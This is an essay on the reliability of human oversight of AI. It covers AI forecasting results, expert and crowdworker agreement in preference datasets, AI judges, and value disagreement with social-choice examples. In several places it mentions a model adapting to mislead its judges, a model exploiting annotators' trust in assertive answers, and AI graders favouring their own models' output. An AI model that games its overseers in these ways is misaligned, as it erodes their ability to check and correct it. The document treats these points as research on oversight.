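### AI systems as forecasters

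AI now matches the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from three companies were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, many of which concern one-off events.

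Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares new AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids this problem by giving ten professional forecasters and many AI bots the same questions at the same time. It then compares the median forecast of the professionals with that of the ten best bots. A head-to-head score of zero means the two groups were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer, far too small a difference to tell from chance. As individuals, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

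Metaculus also tested panels of bots. In the summer, all 274 bots together scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the best ten. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and accuracy began to fall once teams grew beyond ten and took in weaker bots. Metaculus weighted all team members equally, however, and a formula like Budescu and Chen's might have prevented this loss of accuracy.

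These results make AI forecasters plausible members of a panel, at least on ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election. Alexander reports that when the Institute tested them about a year before he wrote, they were significantly worse at *conditional* questions, such as what will happen to the economy if that party wins. The researchers he spoke to thought that AI had improved since but was still behind top superforecasters.

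### What overseers would lack

The Good Judgment Project's forecasters learned their scores, and Mellers and colleagues think this helped to make them well calibrated. They compare the forecasters with weather forecasters, expert bridge players and racetrack bettors, who also find out repeatedly whether they were right. Overseers could easily be given the 45-minute course that the project's forecasters took, but they may never find out whether a long research argument they approved was correct, so the months of feedback that followed the course would not be easy to reproduce.

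Selecting forecasters also requires a track record, and chance distorts short ones. In autumn 2011, the project asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea before the year ended. Its best forecasters began at about 20 per cent, the historical rate, and sensibly lowered the figure as the weeks passed. In December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than untrained individuals at 1.31. Luck evens out over many questions, but Metaculus's 99 shared questions in spring 2026 were too few to rank its ten professionals with confidence. The first averaged 25.3 points and the last 18.6, with margins of error of 6 to 8 points. Choosing a group takes less evidence than ranking its members, which may be why 40 practice questions were enough to select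 Chen's crowd of 15.

A forecaster's long record may also be in the wrong subject. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting world politics. In the catastrophe tournament, they did about as well as experts on most short-term questions but worse on those about AI. Irving and Askell modelled their "superjudge" on the superforecaster, and this result gives them a partial answer on whether skill transfers between subjects. It often does, but a person's record doesn't show which subjects it won't transfer to.

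An AI system in training adapts to its judges, whereas nobody arranges elections or coups to mislead forecasters. Extremising would make the judges' errors worse. If the system found a false claim that the panel thought 70 per cent likely to be true, the formula with a = 2 would raise that probability to 84.5 per cent.

Developers could still score overseers the way tournaments score forecasters. They could ask overseers for probabilities about what a later, more expensive inspection will find, then give the most weight to those who predicted it best. The pharmacist could state the chance that her program will miss a dangerous combination in its first three months on the wards, and the hospital could eventually calculate her Brier score from its incident reports. But her forecast can be tested only if she installs the program, so her record would show how often she approved faulty programs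 and would leave out the sound ones she rejected.

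## Preference datasets: how far experts and crowdworkers agree

For most of the verdicts that developers collect, someone compares two answers from an AI system and picks one, and nobody later checks the choice against an outcome like the pharmacist's incident reports. Developers gather these choices into *preference datasets*, which they use to train models by RLHF and to rank finished ones. In a few of these datasets, experts and crowdworkers judged the same answers, so we can see how much the choice of judge changes the labels.

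### Building a preference dataset

To build a preference dataset, a developer collects requests, often from real users, and has AI models write two answers to each. People called *annotators* then say which answer is better. MultiPref, a public dataset from 2024, contains 10,461 of these comparisons, with answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each comparison, and could call one answer clearly or slightly better, or declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. In HelpSteer2, another public dataset, three to five crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the difference between the two answers' scores serves as the preference.

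Developers usually keep only the majority's choice, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverging Preferences*. The model that learns from these choices in RLHF, called the *reward model*, gives each answer a score r. In the most common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

If response A scores one point higher than response B, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. A reward model trained only on the majority's choice learns the same thing from a three-to-two vote as from a unanimous one.

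### What an agreement figure means

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that two people label the same way. Kappa corrects this share for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance.

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can reverse which of two datasets shows more agreement. In HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations, physicians decide whether an AI's answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these decisions in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians said yes 77 per cent of the time, so two people who said yes that often at random would agree on 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65 per cent of cases. The physicians agreed on 77.5 per cent, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, pairs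 of physicians agreed slightly less often, on 75.6 per cent of items, but kappa was higher, at 0.51, because only about 50 per cent agreement was expected by chance.

Measured agreement also depends on how ties are counted. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of annotators on 209 pairs of answers. One group consisted of highly educated employees with several rounds of annotation training, and the other of people hired from the general public. The groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of pairs and chose opposite winners on 4.5 per cent. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other did not. Counting only the pairs with a winner raised agreement to 77 per cent.

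Early papers mostly reported raw agreement. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found about 73 per cent agreement among the people who labelled data for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In the same year, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers about 63 per cent of the time. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots from 2023, people agreed with one another more than 80 per cent of the time. These studies used different tasks and different rules about ties, so the differences in agreement are weak evidence of differences between the annotators.

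Comparisons on the same items are more useful. In results published in 2024 by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, visitors agreed with experts on 72 to 83 per cent of votes, while two experts agreed with each other on 79 to 90 per cent. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) cites a similar result from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that experts agreed with non-experts almost as often as with one another.

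### Experts and crowdworkers on the same answers

The most detailed comparison is *Whose Gold?* (2026), by the independent researcher Anik Jha. Jha reanalyzed MultiPref to see how often the labels would change if a developer hired only the experts or only the crowdworkers.

Each comparison was judged by two experts and two crowdworkers, so a pool that split had no majority. The two experts disagreed on 50.1 per cent of comparisons. Jha therefore concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6 per cent of the total) where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two pools still chose different labels on 23.6 per cent of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, and in the other disagreements one pool called it a tie.

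Jha calls 9.2 per cent a floor, because items on which both pools are unanimous should be easier than the rest. Whether it is a floor depends on how the other items are counted. If every split pool counts as a tie, the two pools pick opposite winners in 2.5 per cent of all 10,461 comparisons. If a pool split between the two answers counts as a vote for the first, the figure is 29.8 per cent.

Disagreement among people of the same kind could produce numbers like these even if expertise made no difference. Suppose experts and crowdworkers judged in exactly the same way, and on every item each person picked the more popular answer with probability 2/3, the other answer with probability 1/6 and a tie with probability 1/6. Two people would then agree half the time, as the experts did. The pair of experts and the pair of crowdworkers would both be unanimous on 25 per cent of items, and on those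 items the two pairs would choose different labels 20 per cent of the time and opposite winners 10 per cent of the time. These figures are close to Jha's. Real items vary, however, and a mixture of very clear and very doubtful ones would produce fewer opposite winners by chance, so some of the gap may reflect a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. Measuring that difference would require comparing pairs of experts with other pairs of experts on the same items, which MultiPref does not allow.

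On 246 items in Jha's second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors all agreed with one another, and so did a group of recruited experts. The two groups still chose different labels on 30.5 per cent of these items and opposite winners on 8.5 per cent. Neither group consisted of crowdworkers, yet they disagreed about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

These results don't show which pool was right, because many of the requests have no correct answer and nobody recorded one for the rest. If experts and crowdworkers choose opposite winners on a medical question, the labels don't show whether the experts noticed a dangerous error or preferred the more technical of two sound answers.

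### Why rankings hide the difference

The experts and crowdworkers disagreed about many items but ranked the six models in the same order. Disagreements on individual items largely cancel out in a model's average. For example, if crowdworkers give a model 60 wins in 100 comparisons, and experts reverse five of the wins and four of the losses, the model still has 59 wins.

The disagreements did not cancel out completely. Changing pools moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With about 3,500 comparisons per model, chance disagreements would produce shifts of only about 1 point, so the pools seem to have somewhat different preferences among models. The shifts were too small to change the order, partly because a gap of 11.1 points separated the best or worst model from the rest.

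Jha estimates that two neighbouring models, only 0.8 points apart, had a 38 per cent chance of swapping places. He also estimates, by resampling the items, that there was a 28 per cent chance that any of the six would move. The two figures can't describe the same risk, because the chance of any swap must be at least as high as the chance of that particular one, but either would mean that the order stayed the same partly by luck.

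Longer rankings have less room between neighbours. The six models covered a range of about 20 points. Spread evenly over that range, ten models would stand 2.2 points apart. The difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so each neighbouring pair would have about a 20 per cent chance of swapping. With nine such pairs, the chance that at least one swaps is roughly

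1 − 0.8⁹ = 0.87,

close to Jha's own estimate of 0.86. With twenty models it is almost certain. But a swap between two models that are 1 point apart does little harm to a developer who only wants a good one. Jha is more concerned about uses that depend on each label separately, such as training a reward model or checking an AI judge, where errors in opposite directions don't cancel so neatly.

### AI judges and the crowd

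Developers often justify an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether that rate depends on which people the judge is compared with, using three freely downloadable models as judges and samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The results below cover only the items on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| AI judge | Agreed with experts (%) | Agreed with crowdworkers (%) |
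|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7 | 47.9 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2 | 46.9 |

All three were closer to the crowd. When Jha included every item, the gaps shrank to between 2 and 4 points, and two of them could have been due to chance.

The cause is unknown. Jha's remaining guess is that the models' makers trained them on preferences from crowdworkers, which he could not check because the makers have not described that data. He withdrew his first explanation, noise in the labels, because noise should have produced the biggest gap in the most consistent judge, which instead had the smallest.

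Yan and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-4, which agreed with the trained employees on 64 per cent of 85 examples and with the public hires on 44 per cent. The researchers chose these examples mainly because the two human groups disagreed about them, so the percentages would not hold for ordinary items. The two studies also used different models and different kinds of expert, so they do not show whether AI judges generally agree more with experts or with crowdworkers. A developer would have to check each judge against each pool.

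The order of the answers mattered more than the choice of pool. Jha's judges reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45 per cent of items when the two answers changed places.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of disputed comparisons from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. These were the main causes:

| Cause | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
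|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Layout | 20 | 32 |
| Unclear request | 20 | 22 |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14 | 22 |
| Technical level | 10 | 10 |
| Choice between two refusals | 20 | 0 |
| Errors in an answer | 14 | 24 |

In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer discussed style and other considerations in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another example, a user told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both readings are reasonable, so a third annotator could break the tie but would not be correcting a mistake.

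A degree in the subject should help an annotator most with spotting errors, and it gives them no special authority on length or layout. Errors played a part in only 14 per cent of disputes in one dataset and 24 per cent in the other. But these percentages may understate experts' contribution, because an error that every annotator misses never causes a dispute.

Disagreement among HealthBench's physicians also depended more on the questions than on the people. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped some of the conversations using labels from other physicians. Where the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, graders disagreed on 28.0 per cent of cases. Where the information was complete but medicine had no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4 per cent, almost the same as the 13.2 per cent for conversations with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently recognise a good answer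 to a medically unsettled question, as long as the question is clear.

Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variation in their grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a point. Replacing a few harsh or lenient graders would therefore hardly help. Supplying missing facts might help a little more, but missing facts explained only about 3 per cent of the variation. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of case, answer and grader, or on chance. The researchers found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own speciality, but they had to guess each physician's speciality from the cases he or she had received, so they could have missed a real effect.

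Developers can treat a comparison differently if they know it divides people, but standard methods do not reveal this. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge named a winner in 73.1 per cent of the MultiPref comparisons on which people clearly agreed, and in 73.8 per cent of those on which they were divided. They then trained reward models to predict both the average opinion of an answer and how much opinions would vary. One of these models ranked a divisive MultiPref comparison as more divisive than an agreed one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and it predicted people's choices as accurately as an ordinary reward model. This signal is weak, but a developer could still use it to decide which items to send to a larger panel. Some of the disagreements, such as those over refusals, are about values.

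### People who disagree with themselves

Annotators disagree partly because some of them would not give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for this inconsistency in two datasets where people rated items from about 0 to 100.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, in which someone had given the same reply to the same message scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person had no real opinion to report. In another 14, the person seemed to have made up an opinion on the spot, depending on what came to mind. For example, a neutral reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model could seem balanced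 on one occasion and evasive on another.

In PluriHarms, annotators rate how harmful it would be for an AI to answer a request. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring its alarms, and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of requests that a single researcher had judged equivalent, 16.7 per cent of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points, though the annotators may have seen a difference between the requests.

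Ghafouri and colleagues then tested what would happen if a developer dropped the least consistent people. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with how much they varied across random sets of requests. The more consistent half rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. In their detailed simulation, which used five annotators at a time, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. It is unclear how the percentage follows from these counts.

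A more serious weakness of the consistency measure is that it rewards uniform ratings within a theme, even though requests within a theme differ in how harmful they are. Someone who rates everything about self-harm at 95 and everything about privacy at 40 looks more consistent than someone who distinguishes a worried parent's question from a request for methods. Filtering on this measure could therefore remove some of the more careful judges and leave a stricter group that is no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering leads to better reward models.

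Showing people some items twice is a safer test. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least twenty other items before each repeat. In their example, the repeats add $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000. The test needs no answer key, so it would work for outputs that nobody can verify, but it would not catch a judge who makes the same mistake every time.

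Experts should also be tested for how often they contradict themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies on two occasions. For atypia, a borderline abnormality, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. None of the comparisons between experts and crowdworkers in preference data measured this for either group, so we don't know how much of MultiPref's 50.1 per cent reflects such inconsistency.

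### Confident wording

Inconsistency does less harm in training than a bias most annotators share. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether confident wording creates such a bias. They told language models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly. Crowdworkers from Prolific, who did not see these instructions, marked factual errors and other faults in the answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of fault themselves.

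The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, so the crowdworkers had mistaken caution for inaccuracy. A separate group rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. In another part of the study, a refusal to answer lowered the overall rating much more than a factual error did.

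This is some of the best evidence that crowdworkers share a bias that a model could exploit, but it is weaker evidence for hiring experts. Hosking and colleagues used themselves as the comparison group. They knew what they were testing, and they describe their own checking as careful, so they may have found more errors because they spent more time looking. Domain experts in a hurry might also trust a confident answer. A test of this would have to give domain experts and crowdworkers the same assertive and cautious answers and the same amount of time.

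Later work supports the general worry. In the debate experiment, for example, presentation alone swayed people's verdicts on detective stories. Hosking and colleagues also suspected that RLHF makes models more assertive. They found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

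### Professionals who grade AI work

A quick choice between two chatbot answers may give experts little chance to use what they know. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives them much more. It collected legal, engineering, nursing and other tasks from 44 occupations, which take a professional seven hours on average. Other people in the same occupation then compared work by AI models and human professionals without being told which was which. A comparison took more than an hour.

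These graders agreed 70.8 per cent of the time, on a scale that gives half credit when one grader sees a tie and the other a winner. Graders choosing at random among a win, a loss and a tie would score 56 per cent on that scale. The experts were far from unanimous even after an hour of attention, although they were also judging style and appearance, on which professionals can reasonably differ.

An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the professionals 65.7 per cent of the time, only 5 points less than they agreed with one another. It agreed with them less on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 likewise agreed with physicians overall about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement at this level makes an AI grader a plausible substitute for one more professional of average reliability, but it does not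 show that the grader's judgments are correct.

GDPval's graders agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. As models improve, a single expert's verdict may therefore become a less reliable guide to which of two pieces of work is better. With an agreement rate of about 70 per cent, a developer would need several graders per item to detect a small difference, and each grading takes a professional more than an hour.

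Some benchmarks add a stage in which experts settle their disagreements. In HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, three or more physicians reviewed every example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). For *JHealthBench-L*, physicians also settled disputed items in a second review. This gives a benchmark one answer per item, as the eye specialists' discussions did, but for many of the criteria no later scan can show which physicians were right.

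### Whether expert labels train better models

Differences between expert and crowdworker labels matter to a developer only if they lead to different models. The nearest evidence is about label quality in general. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), researchers trained two copies of a small language model to calculate medical scores, then tested them on 50 cases that physicians had labelled. The copy trained on a benchmark's original answers was right 38.4 per cent of the time, and the copy trained on corrected answers was right 51.9 per cent of the time. Correcting the labels helped, but the task was one where a right answer exists, and the researchers compared old answers with recalculated ones, not experts with crowdworkers.

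Giving more weight to reliable annotators also seems to help. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each MultiPref annotator's reliability during training, and models trained this way did better than models trained with equal weights for all annotators. The method rated most annotators as reliable and gave much less weight to the labels of a minority. The researchers did not report whether that minority consisted mainly of crowdworkers. Because there was no answer key, the method had to infer reliability from the labels themselves, which carries the same risk as Khan's filtering by agreement.

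Another approach is to have people label only the items where their labels make the most difference. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labelled most of the data and people relabelled a selected 6 or 7 per cent. The resulting models beat the starting model in 58.1 per cent of comparisons on one dataset and 62.3 per cent on another, compared with 55.7 and 60.2 per cent for models trained entirely on human labels. Relabelling the same number of items at random helped much less. However, another AI model scored these comparisons, and it may have favoured the style an AI labeller rewards.

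If a few well-chosen labels provide most of the benefit, a developer can afford better raters. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that existing reward models already often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can still improve them. That would favour experts for difficult factual items, though not necessarily for questions of taste.

Researchers could use MultiPref to test directly whether the choice of annotators affects a reward model's accuracy. They could train one model on the experts' labels and another on the crowdworkers', then compare how often each gives the correct answer the higher score on questions in medicine, mathematics or programming. They would also need to train a third model on one expert's and one crowdworker's label for each item, and to train all three several times, because even two models trained on equally good but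 noisy labels would differ a little.

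## Disagreement about values: whose judgement counts

That experiment would work only for questions with correct answers, but overseers must also decide questions that may have none, such as whether a reply is harmful, unfair or too cautious.

### Telling a value question from a factual one

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts or values is to ask what would settle it. If a measurement or a proof would, the disagreement is factual, even if nobody can carry out the measurement yet. If both sides could accept every finding and still disagree, it is at least partly about values.

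Many questions mix facts and values. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they feel hopeless. Should the reply include a reminder that the chatbot is an AI and not a professional? A trial might find that, among 1,000 such users, the reminder leads 30 more to contact a doctor and 50 more to close the chat and talk to nobody. Clinicians and statisticians are the right people to judge whether the trial was sound, but they have no special authority on whether the benefit to the 30 outweighs the harm to the 50. A longer trial could answer more of the question with facts by recording who later came to harm, but someone would still have to weigh harm to one group against harm to the other.

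Some disagreements only look factual. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of the year Malaysia became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. An overseer who marks either year wrong has chosen one meaning of the question over another.

### Three psychiatrists

The question about the reminder comes from a real disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 replies by four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised using the scales together in a 90-minute session, then independently scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and how clearly the reply stated the AI's limits.

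The researchers measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. It is 1 if raters always give the same score, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common rule of thumb. Agreement ranged from 0.087 for stating the AI's limits to 0.295 for active listening. Raters disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts and least about those on attention-deficit disorder, though the difference was only about 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale.

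In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different philosophies. One asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and passed most replies that could not. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a safe but cold reply as a failure. The third looked for cultural context. When scoring how well the AI stated its limits, this psychiatrist gave high marks only if it explicitly said it was not a professional, and gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2. The first psychiatrist, who thought it enough to suggest professional help, gave an average of 3.8.

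If one psychiatrist gives a reply 4 and another gives it 2, the average is 3, which matches neither one's standard. Hiring more psychiatrists would not solve this. If one rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has reliability

R = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r).

With r at 0.087, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of 0.22. Averaging 32 would raise it to 0.75, which is excellent by the same rule of thumb, and a second panel of 32 would give much the same averages. But those averages would still blend the psychiatrists' philosophies in whatever proportions the recruiter happened to hire.

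Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would have produced real agreement, which is convincing for stating limits but less so for the other qualities. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so some of the disagreement may be inconsistency, and people interviewed afterwards may give tidier reasons than the ones they used. Differences in strictness also lower this measure of agreement, even though a psychiatrist who always scores one point below a colleague would choose the same reply from any pair, and RLHF usually needs only that choice.

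Asking raters narrower questions might leave less room for differences in philosophy. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated conversations on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed a possible risk and whether it guided the user to human care. But whoever chooses the dimensions decides what a good reply must do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that working with more than 170 mental health experts reduced replies that fell short of the company's "desired behavior" by 65 to 80 per cent. That figure measures progress towards the company's standard, and other experts might have preferred a different one.

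### Safety and preference in different groups

Laypeople's judgements of safety also differ, partly by social group. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They kept the ratings of the 104 who passed quality checks. Raters answered 16 questions on topics such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" counted as a rating of "unsafe".

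A safety specialist at Google also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The specialist and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34 per cent of the conversations. In 30 per cent only the specialist saw a problem, and in 4 per cent only the crowd did. The specialists may have caught dangers that laypeople missed, but they also write the guidelines that raters follow, so they may have applied a stricter policy. Majority voting also contributes to the gap, because a conversation that 40 of 104 people find unsafe is counted as safe. Whether 40 objections are enough to act on is a question of values.

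Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user returned. Thirty-six per cent of White raters and 70 per cent of Black raters called this unsafe. Most datasets use only three to five raters per item. Given the percentages above, the majority of a three-person panel would flag the conversation about 30 per cent of the time if all its members were White and 78 per cent if all were Black.

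Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual. They analysed 1,340 conversations and 252 raters and found that race and gender had strong effects in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. A panel could therefore have the right number of women and the right number of Asian members but still miss a distinct point of view because all its Asian members were men.

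For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Participants largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They agreed much less about whether it should reflect their values, where the average rating was 54 and answers spread widely on both sides.

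The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model rose seven places among participants in Africa, and another fell seven in Asia. Some of this variation is chance, because random samples of 100 people also changed the order of the top ten. Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels of American men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 White Americans did better than representative panels for the population on average, but worse for people who were not White. Even the most popular model was the first choice of only 45 per cent of Americans who saw it beside three others, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

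### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences survive training. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five replies on five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. The replies came from a model without safety filters and answered prompts about gender. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than White participants did.

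The researchers then trained copies of seven language models on one group's ratings at a time. On a 100-point scale, models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.6 points.

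The method of handling disagreement changed the model's behaviour more. The table shows how much each way of combining everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity compared with an untrained copy of the model.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average for each reply | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rater's rating | 14.6 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 3.9 |

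Using every rating instead of a majority vote made a difference of 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between women's and men's models. Unanimity probably did so badly because raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies, which left little to train on. Averaging and voting are easier to compare, since each gives a reply at most one label. Averaging may have done better because a minority's objection still affects the average, whereas a vote discards it.

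Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but the experiment applied a single standard of toxicity to groups whose standards differ. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour depends on whose ratings it is trained on. It doesn't show that the women's models were better than the men's, because men might have scored both sets of models differently. People within each group also disagreed a good deal, so a model trained on conservatives' ratings, for example, would not suit every conservative.

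### Whose decisions people accept

Surveys can measure *perceived legitimacy*, the extent to which people accept an authority's decisions. For *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed 93 American Facebook users decisions to remove contested posts or leave them up. Each person saw four decisions, which the researchers attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. The decisions were in fact random.

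Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries for perceived legitimacy and 1.8 points higher than algorithms, on a scale with a range of 20 points. They also scored 1.0 point higher than contractors, though that gap could be due to chance. The researchers had expected juries to seem more legitimate than experts, as they often do in court. About 30 per cent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26 per cent worried that nobody would vet jurors properly.

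Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more than who had made it, and could move the score by 7.4 points. A developer therefore cannot expect to win over people who dislike a decision just by changing who makes it. Participants also knew very little about the four processes, and one asked what the experts were experts in. People might think better of a jury after watching it hear evidence, or worse of an expert panel after learning how the company chose it.

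### Representative panels or experts

The main argument for a representative panel is that its members come from the population the decision will affect. A psychiatrist does not bear the consequences if an over-cautious chatbot drives away someone who cannot afford a therapist. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers may have their own standards, based on experience that psychiatrists lack.

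Defenders of experts can reply that people do not always foresee the consequences of their preferences. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence that this does harm. Representation also gives little protection to small groups. If 5 per cent of the public had recently considered suicide, a representative panel of 100 would include about five such people, and the other 95 could outvote them on how chatbots should treat suicidal users. The organisers could reserve more seats for people with that experience, but they would then have to decide which groups deserve extra seats.

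The argument for experts is that they can foresee consequences that laypeople overlook. They can also apply a written policy to many cases without relearning the subject each time. But a developer who hires one of the three psychiatrists is also choosing that psychiatrist's philosophy, and may never notice.

It seems sensible to have experts estimate how many users the reminder would send to a doctor and how many it would drive away, and to have a representative panel decide whether to accept that trade-off. Pan and colleagues suggest something similar on a smaller scale, with an expert on each jury to help the discussion. The two jobs can't be fully separated, because the experts choose which consequences to measure. If their trial counts calls to doctors but not users who felt dismissed, the panel may never consider those users.

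### Combining conflicting preferences

A panel that disagrees about values may still have to settle on one policy, and the result can depend on how it counts the votes. *Social choice theory* is the mathematical study of these counting rules. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use this theory. They give an example in which 23 voters rank three options. Suppose the options are policies for a chatbot whose user is in distress. Under A, the chatbot gives a crisis number and ends the conversation. Under B, it keeps talking and suggests help. Under C, it keeps talking but repeatedly reminds the user that it is an AI.

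| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

If only first choices count, B wins with nine votes. An *instant run-off* eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and passes its six votes to those voters' second choices, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The *Borda count* gives two points for a first place and one for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Voting on two options at a time produces no overall winner, because majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8).

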